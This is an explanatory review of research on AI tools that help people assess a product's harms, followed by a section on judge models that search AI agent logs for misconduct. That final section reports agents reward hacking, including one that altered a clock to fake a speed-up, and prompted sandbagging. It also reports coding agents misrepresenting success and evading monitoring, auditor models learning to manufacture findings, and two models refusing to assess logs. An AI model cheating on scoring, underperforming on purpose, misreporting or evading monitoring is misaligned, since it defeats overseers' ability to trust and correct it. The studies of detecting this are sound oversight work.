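People have to decide to do an assessment before they open a tool like AHA!, and many developers never do one. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten "prototypers" at Google, who build early versions of applications by writing prompts for a language model. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while prototyping. The Farsight tool therefore runs inside the program where prototypers write their prompts.

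Farsight first looks for similar real cases. A language model converts the instructions into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Farsight compares this embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. A warning symbol shows how many reports are close matches, and clicking it shows up to 30 headlines with links to the articles.

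The number of matches is a crude measure of danger, because a harmless application in a heavily reported field may trigger a warning while a dangerous one with no precedent will not. Wang and colleagues give the example of a teacher building a tool to comment on pupils' essays. Farsight finds reports about AI and education, but most concern pupils who cheat.

The prototyper can then open a tree of invented harms. The root is a summary of the application, which the prototyper corrects. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, adds possible uses, then the people each use would affect, then the harms to each of them. The prototyper can rewrite or delete any entry and have PaLM 2 regenerate everything that branches from it. Unlike in AFRIA, the prototyper rather than the model rates how severe each harm is.

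Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 prototypers at Google, half of them software engineers. Each person did three tasks:

1. For up to ten minutes, they listed possible harms of an email summariser without help.
2. For up to 25 minutes, they listed harms of a classifier for toxic text with one of three aids. Fourteen people had Farsight, fourteen had Farsight Lite, which lacks the tree, and fourteen had a written guide made from existing resources.
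3. For up to ten minutes, they listed harms of an article summariser without help.

Afterwards, 28 of them also tried a second aid on a mathematics tutor.

People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the third task than in the first. Those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. This is fairly good evidence of learning, since people wrote all of these harms themselves, but it covers only one session. The increase in number does not seem to depend on the tree, because Farsight Lite lacks it and did just as well. However, users of the full version thought more about people an application affects indirectly and about harms that lead to further harms.

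While using the tools, people also listed about four more harms than with the guide. That result is less impressive because they could select harms PaLM 2 had already generated, whereas guide users had to write their own.

Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, then scored the 989 collected harms for likelihood and severity. The scores did not differ significantly between the aids, and Wang and colleagues conclude that quality stayed consistent. But the raters barely agreed with one another, with average kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference, so although people listed more harms, we can't tell from this study whether the quality of those harms changed.

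Participants preferred Farsight's tree of generated uses and harms to its news articles about real incidents. Some didn't want to read the articles, and others found them irrelevant. For an AI mathematics tutor, for example, Farsight found general reports about chatbots making things up. Some of the generated uses were odd, such as scammers using the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. But even far-fetched suggestions helped some participants think of others. A few participants came away anxious because they had learned about many harms and had no idea what to do about them.

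### Finding incidents that fit a new product

Later tools try to make better use of real incidents. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) combines them with model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. Of 450,000 cards on the website Hugging Face, only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from a small set of other cards. RiskRAG searches the 2,672 distinct risk sections and 649 cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model then drafts a report from the results, describing risks and remedies for particular uses. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

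Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers to argue for adopting a model in a hiring application, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary model card for the task. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models, and RiskRAG's reports led them to choose more cautiously and justify their choices better. Both studies measured preferences and decisions, so they don't show that the reports listed the right risks.

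*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) focuses on finding past incidents that are relevant to a new product. Similar wording can be a poor guide to relevance. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, a search by wording found a dispute about the images Adobe had used to train a model. RiskLens found a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, which is much closer to what could go wrong with a wallet.

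GPT-4o first reads the descriptions of the product and of each incident and fills in eight fields for each, including the type of technology, the application domain and the intended users. RiskLens then gives every incident a score:

score = σ(Σ β<sub>*i*</sub>*m*<sub>*i*</sub> + β<sub>text</sub>*s* + *b*)

Here *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the product and the incident match on field *i* and 0 if they don't, *s* is the similarity of their descriptions, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights β determine how much each match counts. A match on the type of technology adds 1.178 to the total, while a match on the way users interact with the system, such as by voice, adds 0.489. RiskLens shows the five incidents with the highest scores. For each, a language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product and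 suggests ways to prevent it.

Tang and colleagues set the weights by having GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 product-incident pairs. They then compared RiskLens's recommendations with those of a text-similarity search for 50 products not used in training. GPT-4o, which was not told which method had produced each incident, chose RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For 150 products from the following twenty months, it chose RiskLens's 85.3% of the time.

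GPT-4o therefore filled in the fields, provided the training ratings and judged the results, so RiskLens may have succeeded partly by learning GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified those judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. Even if every disagreement had unfairly benefited RiskLens, it would still have won about 72% of the time, so it probably beats a search by text similarity. Outside raters would make the result more convincing. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not compared RiskLens with complete tools such as Farsight or AHA!.

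Twenty-one people with experience of AI, including graduate students and researchers, also tried RiskLens. They sketched a plan for assessing a product, used the tool, and could then revise the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, but the study had no control group, and people often prefer their second draft. One participant pointed out that an incident about using data without permission may not apply to a company whose users have given informed consent.

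The researchers turned such comments into 13 more fields, including the country, existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and retrained RiskLens. Its win rate rose to 91.4%. However, they also gave GPT-4o new judging criteria drawn from the same interviews, so the rise does not show that the recommendations improved.

Tang and colleagues trained a separate ranking model partly because the language model they had when they designed RiskLens could not fit all 2,034 incidents in a single prompt. Newer models accept longer inputs, so an auditor may now be able to give an assistant the whole collection and ask which incidents are relevant. Fixed fields would then be unnecessary, but the auditor could no longer look up how much each match counted toward the ranking.

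### How models sort incident databases

These searches all depend on someone having recorded the incidents. Language models increasingly help with that work too, mainly by making it possible at a larger scale. In 2024, only 214 cases in the AI Incident Database had labels from a detailed taxonomy of harms, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The AI Incident Tracker, presented in MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, has since used a language model to label 1,600 cases from the same database by risk, cause, harm and severity.

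Models and simpler programs do several jobs in these databases:

- **Filtering news.** The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards that could lead to one, and unrelated content, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains.
- **Matching reports.** Several newspapers may cover the same accident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) tested programs that use text similarity to match a new report to an existing incident, on 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. It did not test them in the database editors' daily work.
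- **Assigning categories.** For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models voted on which of 20 categories, mostly security weaknesses, each of 6,639 incidents belonged to, or whether it belonged to none.

Error rates are harder to establish. MIT's *Incident Timeline* describes the tracker as agreeing with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That is reassuring only if experts tend to agree, and Farsight's raters hardly did. A pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the model's ratings with an expert consensus on only ten incidents. A model that got a given label wrong a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting it right on all ten. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* accordingly calls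 the work a proof of concept.

Voting can fail because three models can make the same mistake. The OWASP analysis reports that its figures for social harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, are less reliable than its security figures. Only 342 of its incidents came from a collection of such harms, and their descriptions read like news summaries.

An auditor can spot a model's labeling error by opening the incident, but won't find that incident by searching the category where it belongs. If the shopping company from the earlier example searches the category for bad medical advice, a case about supplements filed under "privacy" will not appear. Searching by text as well as by category reduces this risk.

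### Real cases and invented ones

A link to a real incident lets the auditor check what happened, but the original report may be wrong because the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms. News stories also rarely explain the technical cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. If a search finds nothing, the product may be safe, or nobody may have reported the problem.

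An invented case has no record to check. The 93% figure for AHA! means that most of its examples made sense, but it doesn't measure how often such harms occur. A vivid story about a rejected applicant may be easier to remember than a dull incident report, even if the reported incident is more likely to happen again.

Tools that base invented scenarios on real incidents make it harder to distinguish what happened from what was made up. One RiskLens user thought the scenario seemed disconnected from the privacy incident that inspired it. Tang and colleagues recommend that interfaces separate documented events from generated possibilities and from risk ratings that the user can edit. An auditor can do the same in a spreadsheet by listing a source for every real case and the assumptions behind every invented one.

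A better model would solve only some of these problems. AHA! used GPT-3 in 2022, and even RiskLens used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Today's models would probably write fewer nonsensical cases and mix up legal rights less often, but they could also produce far more cases to review. Severity ratings would still depend on whose interests count, an objection that one professional who tried AHA! raised when asked about severity scores.

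An invented case is easier to evaluate once the system exists, because the auditor can test part of it. Suppose the shopping company's assistant generates a case in which an elderly customer stops taking prescribed medicine because the chatbot recommended a supplement. The auditor can write that customer's message and send it to the chatbot. If the chatbot recommends the supplement, the test shows that it can give this advice, but not that a customer would follow it.

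## Do people assess impacts better with AI help?

A tool that generates thousands of possible harms may not improve anyone's impact assessment, so researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. They mostly judge the results by counting the harms people list, measuring how varied those harms are, or asking outside raters to score them. Farsight's users listed more harms than people with a written guide, but each worked alone. Organisations often assess impacts in teams, whose members can build on each other's ideas but can also interrupt each other or get stuck as a group.

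### The brainstorming workshops

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested AI help in teams of four to seven people. The teams imagined that they worked for a company and assessed its product, which was either a chatbot companion for emotional support or a medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. They listed benefits and risks, then proposed mitigations for the risks. Each entry had to be specific enough for a developer to act on, such as "sycophantic relationships with the companion" rather than "mental health".

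Some teams brainstormed freely on a blank canvas, while others used a structured method. In a Futures Wheel, the team writes a trend, such as chatbot companions becoming mainstream, in the middle of the canvas and asks what would happen next. An answer goes into the ring around the trend only if everyone finds it plausible. The team then asks the same question about each answer to fill a second and third ring with more distant consequences. In Empathy Mapping, the team chooses someone the product affects and writes down what that person would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. Each team did this for one person they could easily relate to and one they couldn't.

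Five workshops with 28 people helped design the AI tool, and ten more with 54 new participants tested it. Six teams assessed the chatbot, with two teams for each way of brainstorming, one using the AI tool and one working without it. Four teams assessed the kidney system, using only the structured methods. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On request, it could give a short hint about a neglected subject, write a complete entry, sort entries into groups, answer questions or look up related cases in the AI Incident Database.

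### What the teams listed

| Entries | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The chatbot teams listed 48% more entries with AI than without it. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues write that the increase was 22%, but the counts in their results table add up to 138 entries with AI and 98 without, an increase of 41%. The 22% matches the increase in benefits alone. The kidney teams with AI also had more members (14 people, compared with 11), so the increase per person was only about 11%.

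The totals overstate how much the teams learned about harm. Half of the chatbot teams' additional entries were benefits, and their list of risks grew by only a fifth. The kidney teams with AI listed four more risks than the unaided teams, and three quarters of their additional entries were mitigations.

It is also unclear whether the tool helped people think of more ideas or only added its own. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that share holds for the chatbot teams, people wrote at least 182 of the 242 entries, or about 12 each. The unaided teams also wrote about 12 each.

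Five raters from a pool of 90 then scored each entry. Everyone in the pool was recruited through the platform Prolific, worked in law or AI engineering, and used AI at least three times a week. The raters judged how plausible, likely, easy to engage with, specific to the product and novel each entry was. They also rated the size of each benefit, the severity of each risk and the effectiveness of each mitigation. Their rankings agreed fairly well (Kendall's W was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

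For the chatbot, entries from the AI teams scored higher on everything except uniqueness and novelty, though the benefits they listed were slightly more novel (2.02 against 1.90 out of 3). The biggest gap was in the plausibility of mitigations, which averaged 3.94 out of 5 with AI and 3.31 without.

For the kidney system, most scores showed no clear difference. With AI, the mitigations seemed a little more effective and the risks more specific to the product, but the benefits were less specific to it.

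Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. Most people can imagine what might go wrong with a chatbot companion, so they can recognise a good suggestion and develop it. The kidney teams came mostly from computing, so they may have found this harder with suggestions about transplants. This explanation is plausible, but the raters were not selected for medical knowledge either, and may have been unable to tell a good entry about transplants from a mediocre one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that AI help improved general physicians' treatment plans for cases that called for a specialist. AI can therefore help with a specialised subject, at least when its users have relevant training. A newer model than GPT-4.1 might also have helped the kidney teams more.

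The small number of teams is a bigger limitation than the number of people. The chatbot had only three teams with AI and three without, and the kidney system had two with and two without. One unusually talkative or careful team could account for much of any difference between the groups, even though the raters scored hundreds of entries.

### People thought further ahead

When Govers and colleagues reviewed the entries, they noticed that the risks people came up with themselves were more systemic and long-term, while the ones the AI suggested mostly concerned the model's capabilities. For a chatbot companion, a systemic risk might be that a generation never learns to handle disagreement, and a capability risk might be that the chatbot misreads sarcasm. The paper doesn't report how many entries fit this pattern.

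The scoring may have penalised people for identifying more distant consequences. Across the chatbot workshops, raters gave risks in the first ring of the Futures Wheel an average plausibility score of 3.69, compared with 3.55 for the second ring and 3.32 for the third. Distant consequences are less certain, but they may still be the ones a company most needs to consider. Some of the AI teams' advantage could come from listing nearer and more familiar harms. The tool could also find real cases of romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, and raters would readily believe a risk that had already been in the news.

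The tool's prompt probably contributed to the pattern. It required GPT-4.1 to describe each risk in under ten words and assign it to one of six fixed categories. That format suits a specific technical fault better than a gradual social change, so a different prompt might have produced more long-term risks.

### Why teams preferred to ask for help

Participants in the earliest workshops had liked the idea of AI as an extra team member, so the first version of the tool posted a new idea every five to seven minutes without being asked. The next participants found it intrusive. Everyone had to stop talking to read the long suggestions, and one person called them "patronising" because they made it seem that the team couldn't think for itself.

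The final version gave suggestions only on request and shortened them to hints of three to five words. For the shopping chatbot in the earlier example, a hint might be "customers with little money". The team would then have to work out what could happen to those customers, and might think of something the model wouldn't have written.

Participants wanted hints instead of answers, especially early on. One worried that the AI's ideas could keep the team from coming up with different ones. Another thought the AI taught people not to think. Govers and colleagues add that a team comes to understand a product's consequences by working them out, so giving it a finished list could remove part of the benefit of an assessment.

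By contrast, teams consistently used the grouping function, because participants found sorting tedious and had little desire to do it themselves. Some also wanted the AI to take notes and summarise the discussion. A grouping error is fairly easy to spot while all the original entries are still on the canvas, but a bad summary would be harder to catch because there would be no record of what people said.

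People clearly prefer help on request, but the evidence that it leads to better assessments is weak. The researchers changed the timing of the suggestions along with their length, the interface and the available functions, and the ten test workshops compared only the final version against working without AI. A fair test would give all teams the same short hints, at set times for some and on request for others.

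An AI that helps only on request also depends on the team knowing when it needs help. Teams mostly turned to the AI when they had run out of ideas or time. Govers and colleagues suggest that future tools could detect when a team is stuck and step in. However, a team can overlook people without getting stuck. It could talk fluently for an hour about young customers and never mention older ones, and neither the team nor the tool would notice the omission.

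Time pressure may also make teams less likely to question the model's suggestions. One participant said that under pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". This is a single comment, and the researchers did not measure how carefully teams checked suggestions, but it fits the way teams used the tool. Teams that ask for most of their help in the last ten minutes will read the suggestions when they have the least time to question them. The shopping company could schedule a request for hints after its team has finished its own list, leaving half an hour to discuss the hints.

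### Understanding or reassurance?

Participants also answered questions about the product before and after the workshop. After adjusting for their earlier answers and their backgrounds, Govers and colleagues found that people who had assessed the chatbot with AI felt more comfortable about using it or recommending it to a friend or relative than people who had assessed it without AI (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). They also felt less anxious, more in control and more confident about carrying out a risk assessment. None of these answers differed clearly between the two groups for the kidney system.

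The researchers present this as an improvement, and it may partly reflect better understanding. The AI teams listed more mitigations as well as more risks, and people have some reason to worry less about a problem once they have seen a workable remedy. One participant no longer saw the risks as unmanageable. The AI teams also did not think the chatbot would need less oversight.

But the chatbot was imaginary and the same for everyone, and no developer had built any of the mitigations on the canvas. One participant felt more confident because "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", although only the participants had worked on mitigations. The AI teams had also produced more than twice as many benefits, which could make a product more appealing without making it safer.

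The rise in comfort therefore seems to reflect reassurance more than better understanding. The rise was modest, and average comfort stayed slightly below the middle of the scale. But in a real company, the people who write the assessment may also advise on whether to release the product. If a long list of mitigations that haven't been built makes them comfortable, the assessment could make a risky release more likely.

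People can also overestimate how much AI has helped them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that language models made people worse at inspecting software requirements, the written statements of what a program should do. The models saved no time either, and the benefit people perceived did not match their results. Higher confidence after an AI-assisted assessment is therefore poor evidence that the assessment is good.

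Researchers could test whether AI help improves people's understanding or only reassures them by having teams assess two products, one sound and one with a serious flaw known to the researchers. Better understanding should make people more comfortable with the sound product and less comfortable with the flawed one. If AI help made them more comfortable with both, it would be reassuring them whether or not the product was sound.

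### Stories about health products

An assistant model can also help without proposing entries for the assessment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, used a model to write short stories about a product and left people to work out the harms. The model first simulated a scenario, including the people involved and the world around them, then condensed the events into about five sentences.

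In one story, a therapist uses a program that estimates a student's risk of depression from video of their face. The student has learned to hide distress by smiling, so the program reports a low risk. The therapist skips the questions about suicide and gives advice on managing time, and the student's suicidal thoughts go unnoticed.

The experiment had 45 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, in three groups of 15. One group had only the examples from a tutorial that everyone attended. Another read two stories about the same product, one about a benefit and one about a harm. The third discussed such stories with experts simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Everyone then described at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system, and the researchers sorted the harms into 17 types.

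| Group | Harms listed | Types of harm mentioned | Share in the three commonest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stories | 62 | 7 | 79% |
| Read stories | 69 | 10 | 61% |
| Discussed stories | 68 | 17 | 43% |

Of the harms identified by people without stories, 32.3% concerned well-being, 24.2% loss of a service or its benefits, and 22.6% privacy, according to the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives the total of all three, 79.1%, as the share for privacy and well-being, which together made up about 55%.

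Zhao and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of harms that belong to type *i*. Entropy is zero if every harm is of one type and rises as the harms spread out more evenly. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 for people who read them and 3.70 for people who discussed them. Since 2<sup>*H*</sup> is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy, these values correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 types.

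People with stories listed barely more harms than people without them, but the harms were much more varied. Some of the added types, such as cultural harms and violence made easier by technology, appeared only in the discussion group. That group also had the longest sessions (45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for people without stories), and its simulated moderator repeatedly asked about ethics. A discussion of the same length without a story might also have widened the range of harms.

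Participants may also have repeated what they had read. The instructions for the stories asked for unfair predictions, cultural misunderstandings and misuse, and those subjects then appeared in the answers. Other answers were not about health at all, including one about a biased hiring program and another about explicit deepfakes. If such answers counted toward the total, they increased the variety without improving the assessment of a health product.

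The reported statistics also make the result look more certain than it is. Comparing the discussion group with people who had no stories gave a *t* statistic of about 686, which is implausibly large for 30 people. It probably comes from treating many resampled copies of the data as new observations. Two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44). The difference between 7 and 17 types is still large enough to take seriously, but a bigger experiment should repeat it with equal time for each group.

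Zhao and colleagues did not judge whether the harms were correct, severe or useful to act on. They argue that breadth matters most early in a project, when a narrow list might leave out a whole group of people. Using the stories to broaden an early list is reasonable, provided that someone later removes the harms that don't apply.

### Stories for reluctant practitioners

Volunteers for a study on AI ethics already have some interest in the subject, unlike many people who have to fill in impact assessments. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed meetings at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. Data scientists skipped parts of the templates or filled them in afterwards to satisfy a client. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had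 none.

The researchers suspected that these practitioners had become numb to familiar reports of racial and gender bias. They therefore designed "sticky stories" meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant to the reader's project. In one example, a maintenance program delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it. The lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

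GPT-4o drafts such a story for each combination of harm type and affected person, including people developers tend to overlook, then rewrites the drafts to make them less predictable. The program then picks out unusual ones, has GPT-4o add concrete detail, and keeps the two most severe.

Twenty-nine practitioners tried to identify harms in their own projects. Each did one task without stories and then a similar one with either sticky stories or ordinary ones that GPT-4o had written from a simple prompt. The averages were:

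| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People given sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people given ordinary ones. The paper's introduction reports ten times more, which these averages don't support. Because the stories always came second, practice or tiredness may have affected the change between tasks. But that can't easily explain the gap between the two groups, since both got their stories second and the researchers assigned people to them at random.

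The recordings suggest that people took longer because they were thinking about the stories rather than because they were confused. One participant dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to programs that write code, and recorded no harms in the first task. After reading the stories, this person called one very implausible but conceded that such a program could work less well for code with non-English text. Readers of ordinary stories were more likely to skim them, and one asked whether it was all right to copy a story into the form. The five participants who already promoted responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story.

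A gain of one harm per person is small, but it matters if the form would otherwise be empty. Sticky stories seem well suited to getting someone started, but they are less suitable for deciding which harms deserve the most attention, because the program deliberately selects severe and surprising events. A developer might spend a week preventing a memorable disaster and neglect a minor fault that affects customers every day. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that some sticky stories are overly dramatic.

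Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything. Nine replied, and the six of them who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or adding safety checks. However, people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified the changes.

### Did the harms happen?

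None of these researchers checked whether the harms people listed later occurred. The workshop products were imaginary, and the health experiment ended once participants had filled in their forms. Nahar and colleagues worked with real projects, but in their follow-up they asked only what participants had done. A longer or more varied list may therefore be more complete, or it may contain more harms that will never happen.

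Suppose two teams assess the shopping chatbot. One lists 10 harms, of which four occur in the first year. The other has AI help and lists 25, of which five occur. The second team has caught one more real problem but has also given the company 14 more harms to consider that did not occur. Whether the longer list is more useful depends on how bad the fifth problem is and how much work the other entries cause, so it can't be judged from counts, variety scores and plausibility ratings alone.

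Following products after release would help, but the results would be hard to interpret. A company that takes an assessment seriously will try to prevent the harms it lists, so a harm the team correctly predicted may never occur. Other harms will occur without anyone reporting them. Research on the public's worries about AI has a similar gap. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws a list of harms from Reddit comments and leaves it to future work to find out whether such worries are reliable early signs of actual harm.

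A quicker test would use products that have already caused trouble. Teams, some with AI help and some without, would list the impacts they expected using only the product descriptions that existed before release. Researchers would then compare these lists with the incidents that followed. The AI model would need to have finished training before those incidents and have no web access, so that it could not use reports of them.

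## How far can a model's judgement of a failure be trusted?

Many of the results described so far depend on a judge model. For example, a judge determined which PersonaTeaming prompts had succeeded, and GPT-4o picked the winners in RiskLens's comparisons. An auditor who relies on a judge needs to know what share of real failures it will catch and what share of its flags will be wrong. The share of wrong flags depends on both the judge and how rare the failure is, so a judge that does very well in a published test can still be wrong in most of its flags when failures are rare.

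### How a judge model works

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt that explains what to look for. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published the prompts it uses to search the logs of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as writing and running a program, and the log records those steps. METR looks for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

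The prompt for reward hacking contains:

1. a definition of cheating, which is solving the task in an unintended way that exploits the scoring or the environment;
2. examples of what counts, such as editing the scoring program, and of what doesn't, such as using an approximation that the instructions allow;
3. the opening messages of the log, which set out the task;
4. the section of the log to judge;
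5. a request for a reason and a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating).

The auditor sets a threshold score for flagging logs and might, for example, read every log that scores 7 or more. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more logs that contain none. METR's judges rarely gave a score between the two extremes, so moving the threshold made little difference. METR also tried asking for several yes-or-no votes on each log, but this cost much more and worked no better.

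The score measures certainty, not severity, so a trivial offence can score high. An auditor who wants a severity rating has to ask for one, as Park and colleagues did with their Detector's risk levels.

The reason a judge model gives for its score helps the auditor find the right place in the log, but it can be false. In one of METR's tasks, an agent had to make a program run faster. It altered the clock instead, so that the scoring program would record a ten-second run as a hundredth of a second. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as judge, gave the log a score of 0. It explained that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with the timers, which would have left an auditor who trusted the explanation worse off than one who had only the score.

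### Why most flags can be wrong

Three numbers measure how well a judge works. The hit rate is the share of real failures it flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of clean logs it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 logs, of which 1% contain misconduct, and the judge has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 98 of the 100 bad logs, but also 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 98 of its 593 flags are right, or about one in six.

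With the symbols from the earlier section on attack success rates, where α is the true failure rate, *t* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *t*α / (*t*α + *f*(1 − α)).

The true failure rate is also called the base rate. The same judge gives very different results as it changes:

| Logs with misconduct, out of 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 10 | 500 | 2% |
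| 100 (1%) | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 200 (2%) | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,900 | 250 | 95% |

Researchers often test judges on collections in which failures are common. A judge with 95% precision in such a test could have 17% precision on an auditor's own logs if failures are much rarer there.

The judge is much more reliable when it leaves a log unflagged. In the 1% example, only two of the 9,407 unflagged logs contain misconduct. But this depends on the judge's high hit rate. If it caught only 6% of the misconduct, misconduct would be about as common in the unflagged logs as in the whole collection.

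Serious misconduct by agents seems to be fairly rare in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% and of evading monitoring in roughly another 2%. The rate may also be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. As misconduct becomes rarer, a judge's precision will drop even if the judge itself does not change.

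False alarms matter more when there are more logs to review. If 2% of the shopping company's 300 test conversations contain a forbidden claim, the judge will flag about six real failures and 15 clean conversations, which one person can read in a morning. If the company later runs the same judge on 100,000 customer conversations, it will flag 1,960 real failures and 4,900 clean conversations. METR set its false-alarm rate at 5% because that was roughly the share of logs its staff had time to review.

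A model can also learn to raise false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to question a target system and report bad behaviour. When they rewarded a model for more concerning findings, it learned to manufacture them. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, but still had to include targets with no bad behaviour planted in them to keep false alarms low. An auditor who tests a judge only on known failures would miss this problem, because a judge that flags everything would pass.

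### Hall and Thompson's test

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with newer judges. The logs came from MALT, a collection that METR assembled from 21 models working on software and research tasks. In about 100 of the logs, an agent cheated without being told to. The examples of sandbagging are mostly artificial. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to sabotage tasks, refuse them or imitate a weaker model. Another model then removed any mention of the instruction from the agent's written reasoning. People confirmed that 1,014 logs were clean.

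Hall and Thompson used two of METR's original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, along with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The OpenTools news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives more exact figures of 98% of reward hacking for GPT-5 and 71% to 81% of sandbagging, which fit Hall and Thompson's description.

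A year earlier, METR's best judge had caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate. That judge was also GPT-5, so a newer model can't explain the rise to 98% for reward hacking. METR had run GPT-5 without extended reasoning, which may explain some of the difference. The small sample may explain more, since with about 100 cases, catching 11 more logs raises the hit rate from 87% to 98%. New models seem to have hardly improved sandbagging detection over the year.

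OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This ratio varies with the share of logs that contain misconduct. A judge with a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce it if about 3.3% of the logs contained misconduct. If only 1% did, the same judge would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch almost every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The first conclusion follows from the figures. The second is right only if the auditor corrects for false alarms. Suppose 2% of logs contain misconduct. The judge from the earlier example would flag 6.9% of all logs, more than three times the true rate. The auditor can work backwards with

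α = (flagged share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

which gives 2% if *f* is 5%. But if the auditor wrongly believes that *f* is 4%, the estimate becomes 3%, and if they believe it is 6%, the estimate falls to 0.9%. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 clean logs that people have checked by hand.

Reading a random sample of the flagged logs takes less work. If 57 of 200 sampled logs contain misconduct, precision is about 29%. Since the judge flagged 6.9% of all logs, the corrected rate is about 2%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends this kind of correction for published attack success rates. The correction does not account for failures the judge missed, so the auditor still needs an estimate of the hit rate.

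The hit rate for sandbagging is the least certain of Hall and Thompson's results, because a model that has been told to sabotage a task may do it clumsily. METR describes many of its prompted examples as obvious and found no unprompted examples of the most severe kinds. A model trying to hide an ability could make the mistakes of a weaker model, and a single log would then look like an honest failure. METR's judges also did worse on sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's written reasoning, but this made little difference for reward hacking, which tends to leave traces in the code.

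Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the logs at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An auditor could change the prompt, so these refusals are only a minor obstacle.

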